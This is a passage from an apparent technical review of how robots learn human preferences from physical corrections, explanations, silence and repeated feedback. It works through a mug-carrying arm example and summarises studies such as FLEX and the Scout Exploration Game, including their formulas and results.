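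The explanation changed what people demonstrated. They let the other features vary more, as one would expect if they were concentrating on the one the robot had named. A robot that gives all features equal weight will mistake this variation for evidence of what people want. For example, if the mug arm asks the user to focus on height, it should not infer from a careless detour that the laptop no longer matters to them. In the other conditions, the robot had no good reason to use the weighting, because it had not told people what to focus on.

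The explanation always named the right feature, so the study measured the benefit of a correct diagnosis, not of the whole method. The robot had to find the underspecified features itself only in the simulations. If the mug arm mistakenly named closeness, it would discount the new evidence it needs about height.

Even a correct explanation can be ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance from the laptop, some participants showed it a comfortable working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as possible. For the mug arm, "Show me how high is acceptable when I go around the laptop" would be clearer than "I am uncertain about height." Participants did not find the explanations significantly less work. Five preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts, and two preferred no guidance.

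*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated paths. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about underspecified ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the underspecified features, so a rule that selects informative questions will choose questions about those. In simulation, reward after five questions was 13.0% higher than with a standard method that starts from everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations.

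Twelve people then answered questions with and without this change, and with and without an explanation naming the uncertain feature. The change and the explanation each improved the learned objective, and combining them worked best. With the explanation, people also found the questions easier and understood their purpose better. When the robot used the standard method, the explanation cut participants' workload ratings from 24.7 to 17.6 out of 100. Participants reported much less physical effort than the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study, but not significantly less work overall. The researchers again supplied the correct feature, so this study also doesn't show what happens when the diagnosis is wrong.

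Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. If the mug arm asks the user to consider only height, they will choose the lower path every time. The arm learns that height matters, but not how much extra distance from the laptop would justify lifting the mug. In the simulations, when only one feature was underspecified, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant "liked balancing the [features]" and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one. Merker and colleagues suggest asking the user to consider more features as the robot becomes more certain. The mug arm could start by asking about height alone, then ask the user to weigh height against distance from the laptop.

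### Asking about the behaviour and the reason separately

"Is this right?" can be hard to answer when a robot arm has shown a path and explained it, because the user may like the path but disagree with the reason. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) proposes asking for separate judgments of an agent's behaviour and its explanation.

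In one example, an autonomous car learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. Four objectives fit the drivers' behavior equally well: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for any object. The intended rule is to stop for pedestrians or dogs. If the car has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it will behave correctly when the two appear together but may not stop for a dog alone. Asking the car to explain its reasons can expose the error before that happens.

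For the mug arm, the four combinations of verdicts suggest different problems.

| Path | Reason | What this suggests | What the arm can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | Nothing is wrong on this desk | Keep the objective and check it on another desk |
| Accepted | Rejected | The path is right for the wrong reason | Change the objective, even though the path was fine |
| Rejected | Accepted | The weights are out of balance, a feature is missing or the arm planned badly | Ask what is wrong with the path |
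| Rejected | Rejected | The arm misunderstood the correction | Drop its interpretation and ask what the user meant |

A robot arm might say, "I kept the mug low because there was a shelf above the desk." The user may be happy with the path but want mugs kept low everywhere. If the arm asks only about the path, the user will say yes, and the arm will raise the next mug wherever there is no shelf.

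The arm's mistake about height could lead to the opposite combination. It could accurately report that it avoids laptops and prefers to carry mugs low, yet take the high path. The user should accept the reason and reject the path. If the arm treated this response as a rejection of both, it might abandon two correct preferences.

A second verdict can help the arm choose among the three readings of the push. Suppose the arm shows a low path around the laptop and says it chose the path to keep away from the laptop. Users who no longer care about height will probably accept this path too, so the chances of accepting it are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under the three readings. The chances of accepting the reason are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, as before. The arm acts on a wrong reading with probability 0.37 if it has only the verdict on the path, 0.34 if it has only the verdict on the reason, and 0.20 if it has both.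 If the user accepts the path but rejects the reason, for example, there is a 75% chance that they no longer care about height.

This assumes that people judge the path and the reason independently. Someone who has just approved the path may approve the reason without much thought, and the second verdict would then add less information. The arm could ask about the reason first, or ask for both verdicts only when the interpretations it is considering would produce the same path.

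When a user rejects an explanation, Mahmud and colleagues have the agent ask for the correct one. If the user can't provide it, the agent offers an explanation from another objective that fits the evidence, and the user chooses the better of the two. The agent then rules out objectives that conflict with the user's choice. For objectives that are weighted sums, the researchers show that each choice between randomly generated explanations can halve the remaining ambiguity, so four choices are enough to remove at least 90% of it.

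That result depends on reliable answers. In the version for weighted sums, the agent assigns zero probability to any objective that conflicts with an answer, so one careless choice can permanently exclude what the user wants. The mug arm should only lower the probability, as in the calculation with the three readings, so that later evidence can reverse a mistake. The arm also needs to give reasons its user can judge. The method assumes a critic who can tell which features make a situation good or bad, and some of its explanations are lists of numbers showing how much each feature contributed. Someone with a mug to move may find it easier to choose between "I kept the mug low because of the shelf" and "I kept the mug low because you always want it low."

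## Handling silence and further corrections

On the next trip, the robot arm carrying the mug takes the high path around the laptop, and the user does nothing. The arm's designer has to decide whether the arm should learn anything from the user's silence.

Many learning methods treat an uncorrected action as an approved one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give this assumption a formal basis. They treat whatever a person does as a choice among options, each of which leads to a path. As in the model of pushes, better-scoring choices are more likely:

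P(choice | objective) ∝ exp(β × score of the path the choice leads to)

Here β measures how reliably people choose the better option. When a robot has an off switch, for example, the user can press it or do nothing. Doing nothing lets the robot follow its planned path, so a user who does nothing has in effect chosen that path.

Suppose the arm starts with equal probabilities that the user wants mugs carried low and that the user doesn't mind. In its model, a user who wants mugs low lets a high path pass 45% of the time, because pulling the arm down takes effort, and a user who doesn't mind lets it pass 90% of the time. After three high trips without a correction, the probability that the user doesn't mind rises to 89%. But if the user watches only 30% of trips, it should rise to only 61%.

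Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot never observes the full set of options a person has, and may misjudge it. Someone who has left the room, or who doesn't know they may push the arm, hasn't chosen its path by not correcting it.

### How competence changes what people let pass

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether people correct a robot when, and only when, it needs correcting. Sixty people each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Half supervised a weak arm, which would have succeeded in 25% of trials without help, and half supervised a strong one, which would have succeeded in 75%. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. The arm actually followed preset paths and learned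 nothing, and everyone received the full bonus.

The arm also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion is short and efficient, which is what people expect if they already know the goal. Legible motion lets a viewer work out the goal early, usually by exaggerating the direction of travel. An arm heading for the left of two neighbouring holes would swing further left than it needed to. Illegible motion starts towards goals other than the real one.

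The researchers expected people to trust the strong arm, and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They expected people to distrust the weak arm and correct it unnecessarily. They reported the opposite for correction timing, missed failures and unneeded corrections.

| Average result | Weak arm | Strong arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
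| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

Their alternative explanation is that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately people judged when to intervene.

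The figures for missed failures are doubtful, however, because they don't fit the paper's counts. The weak arm was heading for failure in 1,440 trials and for success in 480, and people corrected it 1,411 times. If they missed 11.3% of the failures, they corrected about 1,278 of them. The other 133 corrections would then have been unneeded, which is 28% of the successes rather than the reported 2%. Swapping the two arms' rates for missed failures gives 1,409 corrections, almost the number counted. If the paper swapped them by mistake, people missed more of the strong arm's failures, as the researchers first predicted.

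Wang and colleagues advise designers to trust silence less when the robot is highly competent, because failures made up 7.1% of the strong arm's uncorrected trials and 4.1% of the weak arm's. Those percentages don't fit the reported rates either, and they fit the swapped rates only if they are swapped between the arms too. The difference between them was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first few trials. The findings about early and unneeded corrections don't depend on the doubtful figures. It seems safe to conclude that competence affects when people intervene, but not that silence is better evidence for one arm than for the other.

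The study also tested whether people trade effort against precision. Harder pushes were correlated with more precise corrections, but the correlations were tiny, from 0.01 to 0.18, so a robot shouldn't assume that a forceful push is accurate.

### Who is watching, and when they step in

The meaning of silence also depends on the supervisor's experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and sent it a new waypoint when they thought it was in difficulty. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Only five people counted as experienced, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, ten seconds of silence from a novice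 may mean that all is well, while an expert who is silent for that long may already have seen the problem and be waiting for the robot to solve it.

People also seem to react to a run of poor progress more than to a single bad action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks. The researchers judged its actions using a reference model that could already do the tasks. The robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not people took over. What set the takeovers apart was that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The researchers therefore model intervention as likely when

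value now − value k steps ago < δ

where value is the reference model's estimate of how well the task is going, and δ is the least progress that people will put up with. A robot that reads approval into each quiet moment will approve the start of every mistake.

The pick-and-place data show how long people can stay silent before correcting a robot. An enlarged set from 120 people contains 3,585 corrections, but Wang and Fitzgerald needed corrections from the first 90% of the planned movement, which left only 876. About three-quarters of the corrections therefore came in the last tenth of the movement, and the long silence before them did not mean that people approved of what the robot was doing.

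Silence can still be informative. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how interventions come about and learns from moments with and without one, which lets a robot learn from only a handful of interventions. The model includes the person's expectations of the robot, so it allows that a person may stay silent because they expect the robot to recover. For the mug arm, a cautious rule would be to count silence only when the user was watching, had time to react and could see the relevant part of the path, and even then to give it much less weight than an explicit yes. This rule is a suggestion that nobody appears to have tested.

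### Learning from the moment of a correction

If people step in when a robot's motion starts to look wrong, the timing of a correction should help to show what they wanted. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this on the 3,585 corrections. They trained a neural network to predict when a person would intervene, given the robot's motion and a supposed goal. They then ran the reasoning backwards, so that a goal became more probable if it would have led the person to intervene at about the time they did. A second model predicted the goal from where the person first grasped the gripper and how they began to move it. The combined estimate was:

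P(goal | timing, first movement) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(first movement | goal)^0.2

Suppose the robot arm is carrying a mug to one of three coasters when the user grabs the arm. The timing of the grab rules out one coaster, and the first movement rules out another.

| Coaster | P(timing given this goal) | P(first movement given this goal) | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
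| Middle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

Neither clue alone would separate the left coaster from both of the others.

In the experiment, the combined estimate was significantly closer to the true goal than either model's estimate alone when the correction came in the first 90% of the movement. When the researchers included later corrections, the combined estimate was worse than the one based on the first movement alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the gripper, because people usually released it very near the goal. Combining the models therefore helps a robot guess the goal sooner only for the minority of corrections that come early, and the researchers have not yet built the method into a robot that responds in real time.

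The network predicted interventions better when the researchers removed the robot's distance from the goal from its inputs, which suggests that people attend more to whether the robot is moving as they expect. The order of events matters too, since five of Wang and Fitzgerald's six models became worse at forecasting a correction when the researchers shuffled the moments before it. A robot that forecasts corrections could treat silence as stronger evidence when it had predicted a correction and none came, though this use of forecasts is also untested.

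### Seeing the result and correcting again

One correction is rarely enough, so the user needs to see its effect before giving another. With FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the user watches the robot's current path and types a correction. FLEX edits its features, relearns the weights and plans a new path, which the user then watches and corrects. The language model also receives the earlier corrections, so it can interpret a new correction that refers to an earlier one.

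The researchers tested this with sequences of five corrections, changing the objects on the table between rounds. In one sequence, a robot carries coffee for a user who wants to protect all electronics:

1. The user wrongly thinks a bowl matters and says to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for the bowl.
2. A laptop appears. The user says not to spill on it, and the robot adds a feature for that too.
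3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop and draws the coffee towards it. The user says, "Wait, ignore the bowl now," and the robot removes the bowl feature.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both, although it has no feature for the phone, and the user is satisfied.
5. Someone takes the laptop away, and the robot no longer avoids the phone. The user objects, and the robot widens its laptop feature to cover all electronics.

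After each round, the researchers scored the robot's current features on all five table layouts to check whether new learning had undone earlier learning. In simulation, FLEX learned the user's objective after one or two corrections and kept scoring well on earlier and later layouts. The comparison systems got worse as corrections accumulated. They collected irrelevant features, failed to widen features that were too narrow, and fitted the latest layout at the expense of the others. For instance, a system that can only add features cannot remove the bowl once it has been added.

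Twelve people then used FLEX and two of the other systems for five rounds each. One of those systems only added features, and participants rated FLEX significantly better than it at doing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other parts of the task alone. The other started with a long list of features and only removed them. FLEX was rated significantly better than that system at understanding intent, but its advantage in leaving other parts of the task alone was not significant (p = 0.074). Participants watched a simulated arm and could replay the ideal path beside the current one. A user at home has no ideal path to compare with, so mistakes would be harder to spot.

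FLEX would not fix the mug arm's current mistake, because the problem is a wrong weight, not a missing feature. FLEX learns weights only from demonstrations, even when a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop" implies something about them, so the user would also have to demonstrate a lower path.

The editing steps also make errors. In separate navigation tests, adding a feature went wrong in 8.6% of trials, widening one in 5.7% and removing one in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong edit. This is another reason to list the edits beside the new path after each round.

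### When a correction contradicts an earlier one

Suppose the user pushes the arm carrying the mug away from the laptop, then a day later pushes it back towards the laptop, which raises closeness from 0.3 to 0.8. The basic update adds 0.5 to the closeness weight, returning it to 0. Closeness to the laptop then no longer affects how the arm moves, which is right only if the user has stopped caring about it.

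There are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Possible sign | What to do with the earlier lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The user changed their mind | Same situation, and known features explain the push well | Replace it |
| One of the corrections was a mistake | A brief knock, or the user says so | Keep it only if the later correction was the mistake |
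| The context is different | Today's mug has a lid | Keep both lessons, each with its condition |
| A feature is missing | Known features explain the push poorly | Keep it, and ask for the reason |

The earlier correction may be the mistaken one, as with the bowl. Two corrections can also conflict when the user has no strong preference. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side, although both had a high success rate. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore rewards the robot for trying what people show it, but the robot keeps behaviours based on how well they succeed at the task. Q-OIL reached 10–50% higher success than competing methods. The mug arm can't use this method directly, because it has no measure of success apart from the objective it is trying to learn.

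Ngui and colleagues tested a case where context resolves the conflict. Their robot had to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. They gave it examples of moving away from the laptop with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" examples with the closed cup. A method that recorded only positions learned the same rule for both cups. Models that also received the cup's attributes could tell the cases apart, and the best of them made almost no error with the closed cup. The mug arm likewise needs a feature that counts closeness only when the mug is open, because no single weight on its current closeness feature can represent both wishes.

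The following procedure is advice. It draws on published methods, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Follow the push on the current trip, but hold back the change to the objective.
2. Check whether the push reverses most of an earlier change. A small reversal is probably fine-tuning, and the arm can learn from it as usual.
3. Compare the two situations, and check how well the known features explain the new push.
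4. If more than one explanation remains plausible, ask: "Yesterday you moved me away from the laptop, and today towards it. Is that because this mug has a lid, because you've changed your mind, or for another reason?"
5. Update the objective, and show the user which lessons the arm has kept.

The question matters most when a difference in context might explain why two corrections contradict each other. Any two trips differ in some way, so an arm that never asks could attribute every contradiction to context and learn a separate rule for each mug.

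### Undoing an update

Pushing the arm back is a poor way to undo a push. If the user pushes it back towards the laptop and again lifts it by accident, the laptop weight goes from −0.5 to 0 and the height weight from −0.1 to +0.2. This erases what the robot learned about the laptop and makes it prefer to carry mugs high. Users need a separate undo command, such as a button or a phrase.

To undo the latest update, the arm only has to restore a saved copy of the weights. It should also be able to restore one weight at a time. A user who hears that the arm now gives less weight to height could say "undo that part". The arm would then return the height weight to −0.4 and keep the closeness weight at −0.5, which is what the user wants.

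Removing an older correction is harder. The arm could subtract the change that correction made, but the user gave every later push in response to a path the old correction had helped shape. Without it, they might have pushed differently or not at all. A safer method is to relearn from the log without that correction, then show the user the new path before adopting it. The arm should also discard any confidence it gained from silence since the faulty update, because the user has just shown that this silence wasn't approval.

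All of this requires the arm to record each correction, the situation in which it was made, and the change that followed. It is also a reason to learn from one correction at a time while the user is present, because with the batch updates that Habibian and colleagues describe, the user might not know which correction to undo. These suggestions follow from how the updates work, but they too are untested as user features.

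### Deciding when to stop

The obvious rule is to stop teaching after a run of trips without corrections, but such a run can occur while the arm still makes errors. If the arm goes wrong on a quarter of its trips and the user catches every error, the chance of ten trips in a row without a correction is 6%. If the user catches only half the errors, the chance rises to 26%.

Even an attentive user can stop teaching too early if the trips are too alike. In the fourth round of the coffee sequence, the robot avoided the phone only because the laptop was next to it, and more trips past the same two objects would never have shown that it hadn't learned to avoid the phone itself. People can also teach longer than necessary, as they did when the robot's questions revealed little of what it had learned.

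No published test appears to have settled on a good stopping rule. A reasonable one would require three things before the arm works alone:

- The user has explicitly accepted its behaviour in situations chosen to separate the remaining interpretations, such as a desk with a phone and no laptop.
- The interpretations that the arm still considers plausible would lead to the same path, or to paths the user likes about equally, on the desks where it will work.
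- No contradiction or unexplained push is still waiting for an answer.

The arm should also be able to resume learning after it has stopped. If it encounters a new kind of object or a new user, it should say so and offer to start learning again. For example, if there is a tablet on the desk and the arm has never seen one before, it could show its planned path and ask before carrying a full mug past the tablet.

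## A full feedback loop in an experiment: the Scout Exploration Game

An experiment on the whole loop has to record what the robot learned, what the user thinks it learned and how much the user trusts it. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, recorded all three for the same people. They used a browser game with three simulated robot scouts instead of a physical robot. This let them know each user's true objective exactly and change what the scouts told users without changing how the scouts learned.

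### One round of the game

In the Scout Exploration Game, the user commands three scouts who must cross an unknown area of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting resources. The goals conflict, because a detour to check a device takes time. The objective, which Yuan and colleagues call a value function, weights each goal by its importance, and the four weights add up to 100%.

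Only the user can see the true weights. The scouts start by assuming 25% for each goal. The user, for their part, sees the area only through the scouts' map and cannot steer them. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The scouts observe the tiles near them and update the map.
2. Each scout proposes a path and, in some versions of the game, explains it.
3. The user accepts or rejects each of the three proposals, then rates how satisfied they are with the scouts' communication.
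4. The scouts update their estimate of the four weights.
5. A scout whose proposal the user accepted follows it as far as possible. The others make new plans with the updated weights and carry them out without asking again.

The last step makes the scouts rely on what they have learned. If they could keep proposing until the user agreed, the user would in effect be controlling them remotely.

The scouts propose whatever plan is best under their current estimate, even if another proposal would teach them more. Yuan and colleagues reason that the most informative proposal is usually one the scouts are very unsure about, and that proposing it makes them look unreliable. Proposing the best plan shows the user what the scouts have learned. For example, if devices matter and all three proposals ignore them, the user can see the mistake. Edmonds's *Learning How and Why* (2021) describes an earlier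 version of the system that made the proposals expected to change its estimate most. Neither work compares the two approaches.

Showing only the best plans gives the scouts little evidence about plans they wrongly consider bad. Merker and colleagues warn of a related problem. When a robot shows people only acceptable behaviour, an objective fitted to their answers gives too high a score to behaviour they would reject.

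### Taking an answer literally

The scouts score a plan with a weighted sum, as the mug arm does. The features here are how far the plan would achieve each of the four goals by the end of the game. The scouts can't see the whole map, so they average over simulations of what the hidden tiles might contain.

A sensible user accepts a proposal if the team would do better with it than without it, but people make mistakes. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, a dissertation that covers the same experiment, writes the chance of an acceptance in this form:

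P(accept) = exp(β₁ × score with) / [exp(β₁ × score with) + exp(β₁ × score without)]

"Score with" covers the team plans that include the proposal, and "score without" covers those that leave it out. The constant β₁ says how reliably the user picks the better option. The scouts then move their weights in the direction that makes the user's answers more probable. For a single proposal, the formulas reduce to:

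after an acceptance: change in θ = η × β₁ × (1 − P(accept)) × (features with − features without)

after a rejection: change in θ = −η × β₁ × P(accept) × (features with − features without)

Here η is the step size. As in the rule for learning from pushes, the change depends on the difference in features between two options. The new factor, which contains P(accept), makes the change small after an expected answer and larger after a surprising one. The scouts add up the changes from all three proposals, then adjust the weights so that none is negative and they still total 100%.

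Suppose one scout proposes a detour to a suspicious device. The team plan with the detour scores 0.4 higher on the devices feature and 0.4 lower on the time feature than the plan without it, and the same on the other two features. With equal weights, the gain and the loss cancel out, so P(accept) is 0.5. Let β₁ be 1 and η be 0.5. If the user accepts, the weight on devices rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, from 0.25 to 0.35, and the weight on time falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

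### Learning from the answers the user did not give

People who know they are teaching may choose an answer for its effect on the learner. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where someone who says they like warm coffee usually means they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot".

Three proposals allow eight combinations of acceptances and rejections. The scouts work out where each combination would have moved their weights, and assume that a helpful user tends to pick the one that brings them closest to the true weights, θ*:

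P(answers | θ*) ∝ exp(−β₂ × squared distance between the updated weights and θ*)

The constant β₂ says how carefully the user chooses. This model of the user adds a second change to the weights:

extra change in θ = 2β₂η² × (g for the answers given − average g over all eight combinations)

g is the change from the literal reading before the scouts multiply it by η. The average gives more weight to the combinations the user was more likely to choose. In the example with one proposal, the only alternative was a rejection, which would have moved the weights the other way. If β₂ is 0.5, the extra change is about 0.05, so the weight on devices becomes about 40% and the weight on time about 10%. This extra change does not shrink when the scouts already expected the answer, so even a predictable acceptance moves the weights.

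The scouts don't know θ*, which they are trying to learn, so in its place they use the weights they reached by taking the answers literally. Judged against that target, the answers the user gave are always the best of the eight, so the scouts will treat a careless click as skilled teaching. The model also assumes that the user knows the scouts' current weights, because otherwise the user could not predict where an answer would lead.

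The method adapts the one in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by Yuan and others. Every group played the game with the same learning method, so the results don't show how much the second change contributes.

### Choosing an explanation

The scouts build explanations by filling in templates with facts about their plans and current weights. Some templates compare the plan with an alternative, and some are shortened versions of messages the user has already seen. The idea for the short versions comes from research on apes. Many chimpanzees raise an arm when they are about to hit a playmate, and over time the raised arm alone becomes an invitation to play.

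To choose among the templates, the scouts predict how satisfied the user would be with each one. Edmonds gives the rule from the earlier version:

choose the explanation with the highest value of: expected satisfaction − λ × cost

The scouts predict the user's ratings with a hidden Markov model, in which the user's taste in explanations can't be observed and may change from round to round. After each rating, the scouts raise the probability of the tastes that would best account for it, allow for some change in taste, and predict a rating for every template. Suppose they expect a rating of 4.2 for a long explanation with a cost of 3, and 3.9 for a short one with a cost of 1. If λ is 0.2, the long one scores 3.6 and the short one 3.7, so they show the short one.

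This rule favours explanations that users like, which may not be the ones that best correct a misunderstanding. During the game, users also stated what they thought the scouts had learned. Those answers would have revealed misunderstandings directly, but the researchers used them only for analysis.

### Who took part and what they saw

The participants were students at two Californian universities, who received course credit. Each participant got one of seven sets of weights. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to everything except resources. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the game.

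| Group | What accompanied each proposed path | Average rounds | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | A sentence identifying the path on the map | 15.4 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | The path's main benefit, such as saving time | 16.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | The main benefit, the cost to other goals and changes in the scouts' weights | 16.2 | 32.3 minutes |

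After every two rounds, users set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. After every five rounds, they answered questions about trust.

The analysis covers 135 people, 45 in each group, out of the 167 who passed a test on the rules. The researchers dropped 19 for failing attention checks during the game and 13 because their results were unusually high or low. Dropping people because of their results can make groups look more uniform than they were, and so make differences between groups look more certain.

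### How the researchers measured agreement

Yuan and colleagues compared sets of weights with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which measures how far two lists put the same items in the same order. It goes through every pair of items and checks whether both lists agree on which comes first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

Four goals make six pairs. If the true order is devices, time, exploration, resources, and the scouts swap time and exploration, five pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders average about 0.

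Ranking the goals is easier than learning their weights. The user with the mug wants penalties of 0.5 on closeness to the laptop and 0.4 on height, while the arm has learned 0.5 and 0.1. Closeness ranks first in both sets of weights, so τ would be a perfect 1 even though the arm takes the wrong path. So a high τ in the scout game wouldn't guarantee that the scouts made the trade-offs the user wanted.

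### What the scouts learned and what users thought they had learned

| Group | τ between the scouts' weights and the true ones at the end | Approximate share of pairs in the right order | Did users' estimates of the scouts' weights improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% | No (p = 0.776) |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 70% | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% | Yes (p = 0.007) |

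The shares in the third column follow from τ if no two goals are tied, and guessing would get 50%.

Explanations helped the scouts learn. The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game, and the difference lasted to the end (p < 0.001 at each of four checks). The scouts learned in the same way in every group, so explanations probably helped because people gave more useful answers when they knew what a path was for. Edmonds had seen the same advantage in early results from 35 people. Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly in how well the scouts learned.

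The absolute results are modest. Yuan and colleagues stress that the scouts in all three groups ranked the importance of at least 60% of the goals correctly by a quarter of the way through the game. If that figure refers to pairs of goals, as a τ of 0.2 suggests, it is only a little better than guessing. They also found that the scouts' agreement with the true weights had levelled off by then, after about four rounds. The scouts therefore spent most of the game acting on a stable estimate that was still partly wrong, which is a reason not to treat stability as a sign that teaching is complete.

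The order of the groups was clearer for the understanding gap. Users who saw only proposals estimated the scouts' weights no better at the end than at the beginning, despite watching the scouts for about 15 rounds. Users with full explanations did better than this group from the halfway point on (p < 0.001), while users with brief explanations did better only at the end (p = 0.026).

Part of that advantage may have little to do with understanding. A user who assumes that the scouts have learned the true weights, and sets the sliders accordingly, will score better when the scouts have learned more. The scouts in both explanation groups had learned more than those in the proposals-only group. This effect can't easily explain the difference between full and brief explanations, because the scouts learned about equally well in those two groups.

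Users with full explanations estimated the scouts' weights better than users with brief ones at the halfway point, at three-quarters and at the end (p = 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by three for the three pairs of groups, would put all of them above 0.05. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because full explanations told users how the scouts' weights were changing.

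### Why better understanding did not improve teaching

If users with full explanations knew more about what the scouts had learned, we would expect them to teach better. They may have taught slightly better without the study detecting it. A comparison between two groups of 45 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

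Yuan and colleagues suggest that users may have had no attention to spare because they were already following three scouts and a changing map. Users with full explanations took almost ten minutes longer than those with brief ones, so the explanations probably required some effort. But the study did not measure workload, and users may also have taken longer because they were thinking harder about their answers.

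The researchers also suggest that eight possible answers per round are too few for the extra knowledge to matter. For example, a user who cares mostly about devices might read that the scouts now give exploration a weight of 40%. The user would want to say that this is far too high, but can only reject a path that spends time on exploration. A user with brief explanations would reject the same path after reading that exploration was its main benefit, despite understanding the scouts less well.

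This explanation is convincing but incomplete. The scouts received enough answers to learn the right order, but they did not choose their proposals to distinguish between the orders that were still possible. Four goals have only 24 possible orders, and the answers from two rounds can combine in 64 ways. Over 16 rounds, a user accepts or rejects 48 proposals.

Explanations can help even when users only give simple answers. When Merker and colleagues had people choose between two paths, naming the uncertain feature helped. Brief explanations in the scout game similarly showed users what to consider, by describing what each path was good for. Most of the extra detail in full explanations was about the scouts, and a user can judge a path well without it.

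The timing of the results also supports this. The scouts' agreement with the true weights levelled off a quarter of the way through the game, but the groups did not differ significantly in their understanding of the scouts until halfway through. By then, better answers may have had little effect.

The game's sliders could be extended to test these ideas. Users moved them to tell the researchers what they thought the scouts' weights were. A second set, showing the scouts' actual weights and letting users correct them, would let users act directly on what they had understood. In later work by Mirenzi and Admoni, repairing the teacher's mental model slightly improved learning.

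### Why trust did not change

Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups. Edmonds had predicted that richer explanations would increase trust. The form of the explanation had affected trust in an earlier study, in which a robot opened medicine bottles.

One reason Yuan and colleagues offer is that trust depends on how socially intelligent a robot seems as well as how well it performs, and a short game may not change how socially intelligent it seems. The study did not measure this perception, so it cannot test the idea. The researchers also left the effect of better learning on the team's performance to future work, so it isn't clear that users in the explanation groups saw the scouts perform noticeably better.

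They also point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so users may have trusted them regardless of the explanations. The wording of the questions makes this more plausible. One was about how confident users were in the scouts, and the other was about how far users expected the scouts' actions to have a harmful outcome. A user who expected the scouts to arrive safely could answer both favourably, even if the scouts ignored the user's priorities on the way. Edmonds's earlier plan included a more pointed question about whether users would trust the scouts to learn a different commander's weights.

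If this second reason is right, trust should have been high in all three groups, leaving explanations little room to raise it. Equally low trust in all three would count against this reason. The article reports only that the groups did not differ, but the researchers have released their data as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022).

Even uniformly high trust would not be reassuring, because the scouts in the proposals-only group had learned less about what their users wanted and so deserved less trust in that respect. Group averages can't show whether individual users noticed this. A better test would compare each user's trust with how well that user's scouts had learned the weights.

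## Testing whether the learned objective is correct

To judge whether a user trusts a robot too much, we first need to know whether the robot has learned the right objective. Asking whether the user is satisfied isn't enough to determine this.

Suppose the mug arm can carry the mug along path P, which stays low and fairly clear of the laptop, or path R, which is just as low but passes close to the laptop. The user wants P and is satisfied when the arm takes it. But the arm gives height a weight of −0.1, and the user wants −0.4. On a desk where the arm can take either P or a higher path, Q, it will choose Q.

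| Path | Closeness | Height | User's score | Arm's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

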